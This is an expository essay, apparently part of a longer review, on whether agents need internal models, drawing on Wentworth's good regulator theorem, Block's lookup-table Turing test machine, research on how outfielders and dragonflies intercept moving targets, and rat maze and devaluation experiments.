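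The policy is also 46 bits long, because a table with 20 rows and one of five actions in each row takes $20 \log_2 5$ bits to write. The agents in the proof could therefore be simple tables of reflexes. Harwood and colleagues state that they make no claim about the form of any inner model. They prove that, in almost every environment, changing any entry in the best table would lower the reward.

"Almost every" excludes many familiar cases. A robot facing a wall stays where it is whether it drives forward or waits, and Thobani's golfer can putt at any angle. Such ties between actions have probability zero if all transition probabilities are equally likely, but walls and slopes are common, and an outsider may learn less from a good policy where they occur. The count also depends on what the outsider knew beforehand. Someone who already knew what the buttons do would learn nothing from the robot's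 table.

### Remembering before the task is known

Classical results in control theory show that an agent that cannot sense the whole state of the world can act as well as possible by keeping a probability for each possible state. Nayebi points out that these results show only that such a memory is sufficient, not that an agent needs one. John Wentworth's 2021 post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* gives conditions under which the agent does need one. Conant and Ashby's original theorem let the controller see the state directly, so it needed no memory.

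Wentworth's agent first receives some data and stores something about them, and then the data disappear. Later the agent learns which task it faces and has to choose its action using only the task and its memory.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner checks the bedroom three times in the morning with a dirt sensor that is right four times in five. The bedroom is dirty on half of all days. In the evening, the robot has to decide whether to go and clean it. On an ordinary evening, a wasted trip is as bad as leaving dirt on the floor, so the robot should go if the chance of dirt is above 0.5. If guests are coming, leaving dirt is nine times as bad as a wasted trip, so the robot should go if the chance is above 0.1. If the battery is low, a wasted trip is nine times as bad as leaving dirt, so the robot should go only if the chance is above 0.9.

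| "Dirty" readings out of three | Chance of dirt | Ordinary evening | Guests coming | Battery low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 1 | 0.2 | Stay | Go | Stay |
| 2 | 0.8 | Go | Go | Stay |
| 3 | 0.985 | Go | Go | Go |

The first step of the proof is to show that the readings affect the best action only through the chance of dirt they imply. "Clean, dirty, dirty" and "dirty, dirty, clean" both give a 0.8 chance of dirt, so the best action is the same after either, whatever happens in the evening. A memory that stores only what it needs will not distinguish them. This reduces the eight possible patterns of readings to four cases.

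Second, the memory cannot merge any of those four, because each pair of rows differs in at least one column. For example, if the robot treated no "dirty" readings and one "dirty" reading alike, then when guests were coming it would make a mistake in one of the two cases. The smallest memory that doesn't worsen the robot's decisions therefore has exactly one value for each probability. Here it takes two bits instead of the three that the raw readings would fill. The saving can be much larger with more readings. A hundred readings have $2^{100}$ possible patterns but only 101 possible counts, which fit into seven bits.

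Wentworth lists four conditions: the agent makes the best possible decisions, its information arrives in more than one batch, its storage is limited, and the later information can select among enough different tasks. Dropping any of these changes what the robot needs. If all the readings came in the evening together with the task, it would have nothing to store. If its memory were unlimited, it could keep the three raw readings. If every evening were ordinary, one bit would be enough, and that bit could be an instruction ("go" or "stay") just as well as a description of the bedroom. If the robot were allowed to make mistakes, it could merge some of the rows.

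When the theorem's conditions hold, the robot's memory is a state representation in use, not just encoded information, because it stands for the condition of the bedroom and the robot's choice depends on it. But the memory need not contain any numbers. Four arbitrary labels would be enough, and nothing about a label indicates a probability such as 0.8. If the sensor were right only three times in four, the four chances would be 0.04, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96, and the same labels with the same twelve actions would still be best. The probabilities are in the memory only in the sense that different probabilities get different labels. An outsider would have to infer the numbers from what the robot does with each label, and three tasks narrow them down only to ranges. The theorem also does not require the robot to predict the result of a trip, because the robot could take its actions from the table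 above.

*Natural Abstraction* extends the theorem by asking when agents with different goals would choose to keep the same information. It uses the statistician David Blackwell's ordering, in which one record is at least as useful as another for every decision if the second can be produced from the first. The robot's count of "dirty" readings is as good as the full list for any decision about the bedroom. A majority vote can be worked out from the count and needs only one bit. But the count can't be recovered from the vote, and a robot that kept only the vote would do worse when guests were coming. Nayebi's related result is that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets and remember nothing superfluous, their memories can differ only in how they label the cases.

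The theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* applies to agents that perform as well as possible with the least possible memory. A trained neural network may do neither, so the theorem may not support one commenter's conclusion that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models. A network's weights do resemble the robot's memory, though, since training fixes them before the network meets new inputs.

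### A machine that converses from a list

Wentworth limits what the agent stores about its first observations but not the rule that turns a memory and a task into an action, so that rule could be a table of any size. Block showed in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that such a table could in principle pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

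Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a very large team of programmers listing all those in which one party's replies make sense, and a machine using the list to converse with a judge. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from that conversation. When the judge answers, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

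Block answered the objection that every programmed machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. He said that a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving would produce its own answers, whereas any clever pun his machine made would be one that a programmer had already thought of. He compared his machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He also argued that the example extends beyond conversation. If an agent's senses can distinguish only a finite number of inputs, a robot could run on a list of what to do after every possible sequence of them.

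The list encodes a vast amount about the world, since it has sensible answers to questions about geography, cooking and Aunt Bertha's childhood. The machine also has to keep a record of the conversation so far, and that record determines its next reply. But it never predicts how the judge might respond. If a machine like this could exist, good conversation would not be evidence of a predictive model.

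*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block considered the objection that the judge could ask about the latest events in the Middle East, which happened after the programmers finished the list. He answered that the programmers could make the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. This may work in a typed test, but it would not help a robot that has to act on this year's events.

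The bigger difficulty is the size of the table. If the judge can choose from only 1,000 sentences at each turn, there are a million possible sequences after two turns and $10^{81}$ after 27, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, made a more realistic estimate. He allowed messages of up to 500 characters, made mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and calculated about $3 \times 10^{367}$ possible messages for a single turn. The volume of the observable universe is only about $10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any atom. An hour-long conversation with fifty exchanges could go in more than $10^{18{,}000}$ ways.

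Block knew that his machine was physically impossible, as far as anybody can tell. He replied, in a passage McDermott quotes, that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the tapes could fit into a head. This reply is fair if the question is what "intelligent" means, because a definition should cover imaginary cases, but it does not help us find out what is inside real agents.

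### What a small agent has to compute

An agent of a feasible size cannot have a separate entry for every history, so it has to handle many histories with the same rule. In McDermott's example, the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and adds that a question about the name will come later. The full table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give, and these branches are identical apart from the name. A program that stores the name in a variable needs only one branch.

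That variable is a state representation, and lack of space is a good reason to have it. McDermott does not allow such devices in Block's machine, because a program that uses them is no longer a plain list. He also thinks a few of them would hardly reduce the total. In his view, a program small enough to exist would have to solve the ordinary problems of artificial intelligence, such as how to represent knowledge and keep track of a topic. He wrote in 2013, when chatbots were easy to expose as machines. Language models can now hold long conversations and fit on ordinary computer storage, so compact policies for conversation exist.

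Physical limits therefore mean that a system must compute its responses rather than look them all up in a table, at least for tasks with enormous numbers of possible histories. But the system doesn't have to simulate what will happen. In one game, for example, two players take turns removing one, two or three coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. From 21 coins, the game can go in 223,317 different ways. A player could search through them all, but could also just leave the opponent a multiple of four coins every time. This rule wins from any pile that can be won, even one with more than a billion coins. Each move takes one division and doesn't require predicting the opponent's next move.

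The rule is compact because the game has a regularity, which somebody had to find, perhaps by using a model of the game to work through small piles. McDermott similarly argues that a program could in principle produce Block's list by taking a working model of a person's mind and calculating its reply to every possible conversation in advance, much as a compiler replaces a calculation with its result. He concludes that anyone who would credit that model with a mind cannot dismiss the list without argument.

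McDermott may be right about minds, but the original program may still predict what the judge will say, while the list only repeats replies that the program worked out earlier. In the coin game, this kind of difference matters when the rules change. If players may now take up to four coins, leaving the opponent four coins loses at once. A player who searches can add the new rule to the search and carry on, but a player who only divides by four has no way to work out that the number should now be five.

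Many tasks may have no such shortcut. For example, nobody has found a short rule for perfect chess. Whether a compact policy can work without looking ahead depends on the regularities of the task, and counting the possible histories does not reveal them.

### Absent, possible and abstract things

In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), a reply to Brooks, David Kirsh tried to identify the tasks that need more than reflexes. He agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts if its senses are tuned to the right features of its surroundings. This works as long as the surroundings contain a cue for what to do next, but Kirsh thought that they often do not. His examples include dealing with other agents whose behaviour has to be predicted, taking precautions against dangers still out of sight, following a new recipe, and making room in a refrigerator for a large pot. He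 added that concepts can be worth having even where a creature could manage without them, because they make learning and control computationally simpler.

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio proposed a more general test in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994). They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or if the agent has to respond in the same way to things that share an abstract property but are physically very different. Picking out the valuable objects in a room meets the second condition, because a coin, a painting and a share certificate share no shape or colour. Clark and Toribio argued that critics of representation had drawn their examples from tasks without these features. Watt's governor, for instance, responds to the speed of a steam engine, which acts on it at every moment, so it is a poor guide to how people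 think about absent things such as next year.

An agent does not always need to represent what it cannot currently sense. The vacuum cleaner cannot see the bedroom from the kitchen, but a fixed rule that sends it through the door works well if the bedroom usually needs cleaning. A young squirrel that buries nuts before its first winter need not be planning, because winter comes every year and evolution could have supplied the habit. The case for a representation is much stronger when the absent fact varies and the agent has sensed evidence about it. Nayebi's result about memory applies to such cases.

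Even then, the agent can sometimes do without a memory by leaving a record in its surroundings. Someone who puts a letter by the front door does not have to remember to post it, because they will see it when they leave.

Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin raised a different objection in *Representation-Hunger Reconsidered* (2014). They argued that tasks about absent and abstract things cannot settle the dispute, because whether those tasks need representations depends on whether simpler tasks do. Past experience can change an agent so that it now responds appropriately, and a critic can accept this without calling the change a representation. This is a reasonable objection to strong claims about mental content. It is much less effective against the weaker claim that an agent needs a state representation, which can be as simple as a bit that records whether the bedroom is clean.

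Tasks about possible actions seem to require prediction, but here too there is a rival explanation. Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager (2002) handed people rods of different lengths and asked whether they could reach a distant object with each one. The rods got steadily longer or shorter, and this order affected people's judgements. The researchers explained the results with a dynamical model, in which the judgement settles into "yes" or "no" as a ball rolls into one of two hollows, and argued that no representation was needed. The experiment shows that a judgement can depend on the preceding judgements as well as on the rod. It does not rule out that people predict their reach, since a system that settles into one of two answers could receive that prediction as an input.

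Abstract properties, such as value, place more demands on an agent's size than on its ability to predict. An agent could rely on a list of valuable objects until it met one that wasn't listed. To handle endless new examples, it would need some way to treat a brooch and a banknote alike, such as an inner state that both produced. That state would indicate what kind of thing was present without predicting what would happen to it.

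Even some of Kirsh's own examples do not require the agent to look ahead mentally. Someone making room in a refrigerator can move the jars around until the pot fits. In later work with Paul Maglio, Kirsh found that players of the video game Tetris often turn a falling piece on the screen to see where it will fit, because this is quicker than imagining it turned. Trial and error is useful here because a wrong turn wastes only a fraction of a second, but it is no use for guarding against an unfamiliar danger if a single failed attempt could be fatal.

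## Experiments on catching and intercepting moving targets

To catch a fly ball in baseball, an outfielder has to run to a place the ball has not reached yet, which seems to require prediction. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* attributes to Saxberg the theory that fielders see the ball's initial speed and direction, simulate its flight internally, and run to the predicted landing point. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described a simpler method that involves no prediction. Researchers still disagree about which method people use, a question they call the outfielder problem.

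### Chapman's rule

Suppose a fielder is standing exactly where the ball will land, and ignore air resistance. The ball travels horizontally at a steady speed $v$ and stays in the air for $T$ seconds. At time $t$, its height above the fielder's eyes is $\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and it still has a horizontal distance of $v\,(T-t)$ to cover. The fielder looks up at the ball at an angle $\gamma$, and the tangent of this angle is the height divided by the distance:

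$$\tan\gamma = \frac{\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{g\,t}{2v}$$

The remaining time cancels out, so the tangent grows at a constant rate, $g/2v$. A fielder who stands still sees this constant rate only at the landing point. The table describes a ball that travels at 10 metres per second and stays in the air for four seconds.

| Time | Height | Tangent at the landing point | Tangent 10 metres too far back | Tangent 10 metres too far forward |
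|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 14.7 m | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 2 seconds | 19.6 m | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| 3 seconds | 14.7 m | 1.47 | 0.74 | Ball directly overhead |

The tangent's growth slows down for a fielder who is too far back and speeds up for one who is too far forward. A fielder can therefore run forwards whenever the growth slows down and backwards whenever it speeds up. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

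The rule also works for a fielder who is already running. If the tangent grows at a constant rate $c$ from the launch onwards, the distance between fielder and ball must be

$$\frac{\text{height}}{\tan\gamma} = \frac{\tfrac12 g\,t\,(T-t)}{c\,t} = \frac{g\,(T-t)}{2c}$$

This distance reaches zero at time $T$, when the ball comes down. The fielder who starts 10 metres too far back would run forwards at a steady 2.5 metres per second and meet the ball without working out where or when it would land. For a ball hit to one side, the fielder can add a second rule and run so that the ball stays in the same compass direction, which psychologists call the constant bearing strategy. Sailors use the same fact as a warning, because a ship that gets closer while its bearing stays the same is on course to collide with theirs.

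Chapman's rule is feedback control, in which the error is any change in how fast the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grows. The proof that the rule works uses the law of falling bodies, but the fielder does not need to know that law, just as a cruise control does not need the equations its designer used.

### Altering the ball's flight

An ordinary catch cannot show which method a fielder is using, because both methods lead to the right place along similar paths. The same is true of a third method, the linear optical trajectory strategy, in which the fielder runs so that the ball's image appears to travel in a straight line. *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) distinguished the three methods by changing the ball's motion in mid-air in a way that is physically impossible.

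Twelve university players, eight in baseball and four in softball, wore headsets and chased virtual balls around a room 40 feet square while the researchers recorded the positions of the players' heads and gloves. The computer altered the ball's vertical motion partway through some flights.

The ball in the table shows how such a change separates the theories. Suppose that from its highest point it falls at a steady 9.8 metres per second instead of speeding up. It still lands in the same place after four seconds. A fielder who had predicted the landing point from the first half of the flight would stand there and wait. But from that spot the tangent now stays at 0.98 instead of continuing to grow, so a fielder who followed Chapman's rule would start to run forwards. The linear optical trajectory strategy gives a third prediction, because it links the ball's vertical and sideways motion in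 the fielder's view, while the two are separate under Chapman's rule and the bearing rule.

The players moved forwards and backwards as Chapman's rule predicts, not as the other two theories do. Warren concluded that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads". The famous counterexample is Willie Mays, who turned his back on the ball in the 1954 World Series, ran to the fence and caught the ball over his shoulder. Brown University (2010), where the researchers worked, replied that the catch is famous because fielders rarely catch a ball this way, and that Mays may have been lucky.

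The experiment is good evidence against the idea that fielders make one prediction at the start and run to that spot. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising the prediction, since they would then also respond to a change in mid-air. Zhao (2015) acknowledges this in *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target*, a thesis supervised by Warren. Neither altering the ball's flight nor hiding the ball can rule out that people use what they see to update a model and then act on it.

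### Hiding the target

If people have a detachable model of a moving target, it should guide them for a while after the target disappears. In a 2015 review, Zhao and Warren found that people quickly get worse at walking, driving, reaching and catching when they cannot see. People who look at a spot up to 9 metres away and then walk to it with their eyes closed do about as well as with their eyes open, but at 12 metres or more their stopping points vary much more. Drivers who changed lanes in a simulated dark tunnel usually failed to straighten up in the new lane. People who saw an approaching tennis ball only in 20-millisecond glimpses caught it as well as usual when the gaps between glimpses were 40 milliseconds, but missed more often when the gaps were 80 milliseconds.

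Some of this work does show that people keep track of what they cannot see. In one task, people looked at a target, closed their eyes, and walked off at an angle until the experimenter told them to turn and walk to the target. They did this with reasonable accuracy. They had to update the target's direction as they walked, so a memorised distance or a movement planned in advance would not have been enough. They therefore used a state representation. Zhao accepts that they had a spatial memory but denies that this shows people normally steer by a model when they can see.

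The targets in those walking studies stood still. In Zhao and Warren's *Intercepting a moving target* (2017), ten people walked to intercept a green bar in virtual reality. The bar appeared 8.8 metres ahead and 2 metres to one side, and moved across their view at 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 metres per second. After 2.5 seconds it passed behind an invisible screen. From then on the bar stayed clear, blurred to one of four degrees, or vanished. Each person did 144 trials.

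If people steer by what they currently see, errors should grow with the blur and be largest when the bar vanishes. If an internal model takes over once the view is bad enough, errors should stop growing at that point. If people instead keep updating a model with whatever they see, however poor, errors should be smaller when the bar vanishes than when it is badly blurred, because no blurred input would corrupt the good information from the first 2.5 seconds.

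The results matched the first prediction. For the slowest bar, the average error stayed close to zero, probably because people had already turned onto the right path before the bar reached the screen. For the two faster bars, people fell further short as the blur increased, and did worst when the bar vanished. They had noticed the bar's speed, because they turned more for faster bars before the bar reached the screen and continued to do so while they could still see it, even blurred. After it vanished, they turned by about the same angle whatever its speed had been.

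In another experiment in the thesis, people could learn when a target would change speed. They began to adjust their direction before the change, which the constant bearing rule alone would not produce. But when the target disappeared after the change, they again turned by a constant angle. They had learned something about what the target would do, but did not use it to track the target once it was out of sight.

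These experiments are strong evidence against a model that tracks an unseen target for several seconds. They provide much less evidence about a model that works for a fraction of a second. Zhao sets such short-lived models aside because hiding the target could not distinguish them from direct control by vision. This is a limitation of the method, not evidence that such models don't exist.

### Gravity in the hand and on the field

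Francesco Lacquaniti and Claudio Maioli dropped balls from 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 metres, so the falls lasted 0.29, 0.40 and 0.49 seconds. They hid the balls after release, and people still caught them by hand. Zhao replies that with only three heights, people could have learned three time intervals instead of using a model of falling.

Lacquaniti and other colleagues later ran a catching experiment on the space shuttle, where a ball pushed towards the hand does not speed up. On Earth, activity in the catcher's biceps peaked about 40 milliseconds before the ball arrived. In orbit it peaked earlier, as if the catchers still expected gravity to speed the ball up. This shows that an assumption about gravity affects how people time a catch, but they may not be simulating the fall, since a timing rule learned on Earth would produce the same mistake. The researchers later described the brain's model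 as "rather unsophisticated".

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) changed gravity in a virtual outfield and provides the best recent evidence that people predict the flight of a ball. Such a prediction requires a value for $g$, which Chapman's rule does not use. Suppose a fielder knows the ball's real size and judges from how big it looks that it is 40 metres away. If the tangent of the ball's elevation angle initially grows by 0.49 per second, the ball is rising at 0.49 × 40 = 19.6 metres per second. Under normal gravity it will come down after 2 × 19.6/9.8 = 4 seconds. If gravity is 10% stronger, it will come down after about 3.6 seconds, so a fielder who assumes normal gravity will expect it to land later than it does.

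The analysis used data from eleven people. Each ball started 40 metres away and was due to land 3 metres from where the person stood, under normal gravity or gravity 10% weaker or stronger. The direction in which people ran depended on gravity. A controller that kept predicting the landing point and the time left reproduced this dependence, but one based on Chapman's rule and the bearing rule did not. The predictive controller assumed a gravity that was a weighted average, about one-fifth Earth's value and four-fifths the simulated value. This weighting gave it an extra adjustable number, but the rule-based controller still could not match the paths when Aguado and López-Moliner gave it more freedom too.

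The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and people pressed a button when they thought it was back at eye height. Their timing errors suggested that they now gave Earth's gravity about half the weight. They seemed to rely more on what they already knew when they could no longer see the ball.

This result is compatible with the one from the altered flights. Aguado and López-Moliner say that their predictive controller and the rule are almost indistinguishable when gravity is normal, as it was in the experiment by Fink and colleagues. The theory that failed in that experiment made its prediction once, whereas the new controller updates its prediction continuously. Aguado and López-Moliner also leave open whether the brain represents gravity, since a combination of visual cues could indicate how fast the ball is accelerating. If fielders do predict the landing point, they are predicting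 something that their own actions don't affect. This is closer to what the oscillator did when it anticipated hills on the rolling road than to what a planner does when it compares the results of its own actions.

Fielders sometimes have to consider their own abilities, for example when judging whether they can reach a ball. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that Chapman's rule does not explain these judgements. A fielder can use the rule to guide a run, but not to predict whether the run will succeed.

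### Slow nerves and fast prey

Another argument for prediction is that the nervous system is slow. When a target jumps sideways as someone reaches for it, the hand changes course about 110 milliseconds later. If the target changes speed instead, the correction takes about 200 milliseconds, and a ball moving at 10 metres per second travels 2 metres in that time.

*If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2024) simulated two walkers trying to intercept a moving target. One followed the constant bearing rule. The other combined its observations with a model of how the target and its own body moved, and allowed for its own delay. With delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds and realistic errors in perception and movement, the model-based walker intercepted the target in at least three-quarters of attempts at every setting. The rule-following walker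 began to fail as soon as the errors grew slightly.

The comparison may put rules at an unnecessary disadvantage. The rule responded to each noisy reading as it came in, while the other walker combined readings over time. Averaging recent readings would also make a rule steadier, which requires memory but not prediction. Delay alone may not make a rule fail either, since Zhao's simulations of the constant bearing rule had a 400-millisecond delay and still followed people's paths closely. Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, argues that reaching can stay stable despite delays if people use visual information about the time left rather than the distance. So delays make a short-term model useful, but nobody has shown that they make it necessary.

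Dragonflies offer more direct evidence. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* gives their success rate against flying prey as 83% to 97%. Chance (2019), in *Strategies of dragonfly interception*, cites evidence that dragonflies hold their prey in a constant direction only briefly before capture. Biologists had long thought that dragonflies steer by keeping this direction constant, as a fielder would under the bearing rule, but several strategies would produce the paths they fly.

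Matteo Mischiati and colleagues therefore measured dragonflies' head movements as well as their flight paths. A dragonfly turns its body sharply during an attack, and if its head stayed fixed to its body, each turn would sweep the prey's image across its eyes. In 2015, Mischiati's team reported that the head turns to keep the image steady, and that these turns anticipate both the prey's motion and the effect of the dragonfly's own manoeuvres. The dragonfly then uses vision to correct for anything the prey does unexpectedly.

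The dragonfly is stronger evidence for an internal model than the outfielder is, because it compensates for its own manoeuvres. To move its head correctly, it must have some way of predicting how a turn will affect what it sees, and this counts as using a predictive model. The model may be very simple, because a fixed connection from the turning signals to the neck muscles could be enough, much as the Smith predictor calculates how its own last setting will affect the shower. The finding is not evidence that a dragonfly simulates several attacks before choosing one.

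Other hunters seem to use simpler rules. *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) accounts for the attacks of robber flies and killer flies with a rule that responds to changes in the prey's direction. *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly* (Varennes, Krapp and Viollet, 2020) likewise models pursuit by male blowflies with simple proportional controllers. But for fish, *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* (2024) favours separate forecasts of the prey's movement and the fish's own, combined with feedback.

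*Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* (2021) reports that people chasing an opponent sometimes turn before the opponent does, and sometimes turn when the opponent never does. A pursuer who only reacted to the opponent's turns would not make that mistake, so the mistake is good evidence that people act on an expectation, although the expectation could come from a learned habit rather than a simulation.

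### When a planner follows the rule

In *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies* (2016), Boris Belousov and colleagues questioned whether following a rule and planning are alternatives. They simulated a fielder who knows the physics of the ball, sees the ball imperfectly, and plans its movements to end up as close to the ball as possible without wasting effort. When this planner had enough time to watch the ball, its paths fit Chapman's rule and the other rules that psychologists had proposed. When its reactions were slow compared with the length of the flight, or its observations were poor, it relied more on prediction. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, uses this work to address why people seem to follow different rules in different experiments.

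A fielder whose path fits a rule may therefore still be using a model. Straub and Rothkopf showed that the same is true of walking. With little noise and no delay, they could adjust the constant bearing rule to reproduce the average paths of a walker using a model, and adjust the model to reproduce the paths of a walker using the rule. They also warned that these results don't prove people use models.

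*No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) compared prediction with Chapman's rule in simulation. The simulated fielders could accelerate and run like Olympic sprinters, and started up to 15 metres from where the ball would land. In ideal conditions, both methods caught the ball. When air resistance slowed the ball but the predictor's model left it out, the predictor ran to the wrong place, while Chapman's rule still worked. But the predictor did better when there were large random errors in the ball's flight and in the fielder's sight and movements.

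Chapman's rule works despite air resistance. If the fielder keeps the tangent of the ball's elevation angle equal to $ct$, the horizontal distance to the ball is its height divided by $ct$, so this distance falls to zero when the ball comes down, however the ball has moved horizontally. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) mention research in which fielders followed the rule even for pop-ups, whose paths can be far from parabolic. Random errors are a bigger problem, because noise easily hides the small changes in the tangent's growth rate that the rule depends on. Höfer and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing the present rate with an earlier one and averaging both. Their version also answers the objection that people see acceleration too poorly to use the rule, because it needs only growth rates and a short memory.

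Höfer and colleagues also examined whether a planner could work with the same angles the rule uses. It could not do so in the usual way, because the angle at one moment does not determine what comes next. Two balls on different flights can appear at the same elevation while one rises quickly in the fielder's view and the other slowly, and they prove that knowing how fast the angle is growing does not solve the problem either. A planner needs to estimate positions and speeds, which are hard to judge for a distant ball. They argue that the two methods differ mainly in which quantities the fielder tracks, and that the choice between rule and model follows from this.

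A fielder could also acquire the rule without any planning. Höfer and colleagues ran a search that adjusted, by trial and error, a policy that turned camera readings into movements. The search had no model of the ball, yet it found a policy equivalent to Chapman's. Belousov's planner reached the same rule by planning rather than trial and error, which suggests that the rule is simply a good way to catch a ball one can see.

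Even a planner may do most of its planning before the game. Höfer and colleagues tested a standard method in which a computer uses the physics to work out the best responses in advance. During the flight, the fielder only estimates the ball's state and the time left, then applies the stored response. Human fielders could have acquired such responses through practice or evolution, so following a rule that a planner would choose does not show that a fielder is planning.

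## Experiments on choice and navigation in animals and people

Prediction is hard to detect in a fielder who can see the ball, because the fielder may be reacting to it at every moment. A rat at the start of a maze cannot see the food at the other end, and a person choosing between two symbols cannot see which one will bring a reward. Psychologists who study such choices let the subject learn a task, change one thing about it, and record what the subject does before it can learn from new results. A model-free learner's scores stay the same until it experiences those results, while a model-based learner can work out immediately what the change implies.

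### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions and counted their wrong turns. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. Until then the third group made many more errors than the group that always found food. On the twelfth day, after a single meal at the end of the maze, the third group did about as well as that group. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had apparently learned the layout while they had no reason to show it.

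The simplest model-free learner would have improved much more slowly. It adjusts the score of each turn towards the score of the place the turn leads to, so the first meal would raise only the score of the last correct turn. The next day's run would raise the score of the turn before that, and it would take 14 rewarded runs to raise the score of the correct turn at the first junction. A learner that raised the score of every turn it had made on the day of the meal would change faster, but it would also raise the scores of the wrong turns.

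The rats without food also made somewhat fewer errors as the days passed, perhaps because leaving the maze was a small reward. Such a reward could explain a gradual improvement but not the sudden one. People show the same ability. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes an experiment by Jan Gläscher and colleagues, who taught people where each choice led and only afterwards told them what each destination was worth. Only a model-based learner could choose well on the first attempts, and people did. They relied on the model less and less once rewards began to arrive.

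Latent learning experiments show that animals and people can learn how places connect without reward, and later use that knowledge to choose. The experiments don't establish how they use it. A rat might imagine the route ahead, or it might remember which turn at each junction usually leads to the goal box.

### The shortcut that other laboratories could not find

Tolman's more famous evidence comes from a shortcut experiment he published with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish in 1946. He used it as part of his case for a "cognitive map" in his 1948 article *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a round table and follow a winding runway to food, with a lamp behind the food as the only light in the room. The experimenters then blocked the runway and attached 18 straight paths to the table, one of which pointed almost exactly at where the food had been. Of the 53 rats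 that chose a path, 19 took that one. The experimenters counted choices among only 12 of the paths, so between four and five rats would be expected to take it by chance.

*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) collected Tolman's original experiment and every published attempt to repeat it, a total of 47 experiments in 13 studies. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred the paths right beside the blocked one, and in 26% they had no preference. None of the six studies published in the twenty years after Tolman's replicated his result.

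Later experiments give little support to the usual objection to the original experiment, that the rats simply walked towards the lamp. When researchers moved the lamp, or arranged the maze so that the shortcut led to the lamp and the familiar path led away from it, rats did not head for the light, although people in virtual versions of the maze often did. Tolman's rats also chose the paths on either side of the shortcut less often than chance. This is evidence against a second explanation, that a rat added up the distances and turns of its training runs to get a direction to the food, with no map of anything else. Such sums are imprecise, so some rats using them should have taken those neighbouring paths. Duvelle and Grieves also consider the breed of rat, the training, smells and the scoring, and find that none of these explains why the original result was so different.

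The failures to repeat the result don't show that rats lack maps. A frightened or curious rat may explore a table with 18 new paths instead of looking for food. A rat might also reasonably try to get back onto the route it knew. But across the experiments, rats that chose a path next to the blocked one did not favour the side more likely to meet the old route, so Duvelle and Grieves think many were repeating the movement they had learned.

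The human versions give a better reason for caution. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (2018), people walked through a virtual copy of the maze. Duvelle and Grieves report that the group that took the shortcut most often was no better than the others at pointing to the goal afterwards, and that people drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze whether or not they had found the shortcut. Those who missed it therefore had information about the layout that they did not use when they chose a path. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze is a poor test of cognitive maps, but add that much other evidence supports the existence of such maps.

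### Making the food unpleasant

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised a test that doesn't involve navigation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, they let the rats eat the pellets and injected them with a drug that made them ill, until the rats refused the pellets. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

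Withholding the pellets is essential because a rat that still received them would taste them, dislike them and press less, as any model-free learner would. Without pellets, a model-free learner has only the score for pressing that it learned when the food was good, so it should press as much as a rat that has not been made ill. A rat that presses because it expects a pellet should press less from the start, and Adams and Dickinson's rats did press less.

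A rat might also press less because it felt generally unwell or discouraged. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the standard remedy of training two actions for two different foods and devaluing only one food. The lever itself could still remind the rat of the bad food and repel it. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single pole, which rats pushed one way for one food and the other way for another. After the researchers devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. The pole was the same in both cases, so the rats must have connected each movement with its own result.

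This is good evidence that the rat uses a predictive model, though a tiny one. The rat needs to know what a press produces and what that outcome is now worth, but it does not have to predict more than one step ahead.

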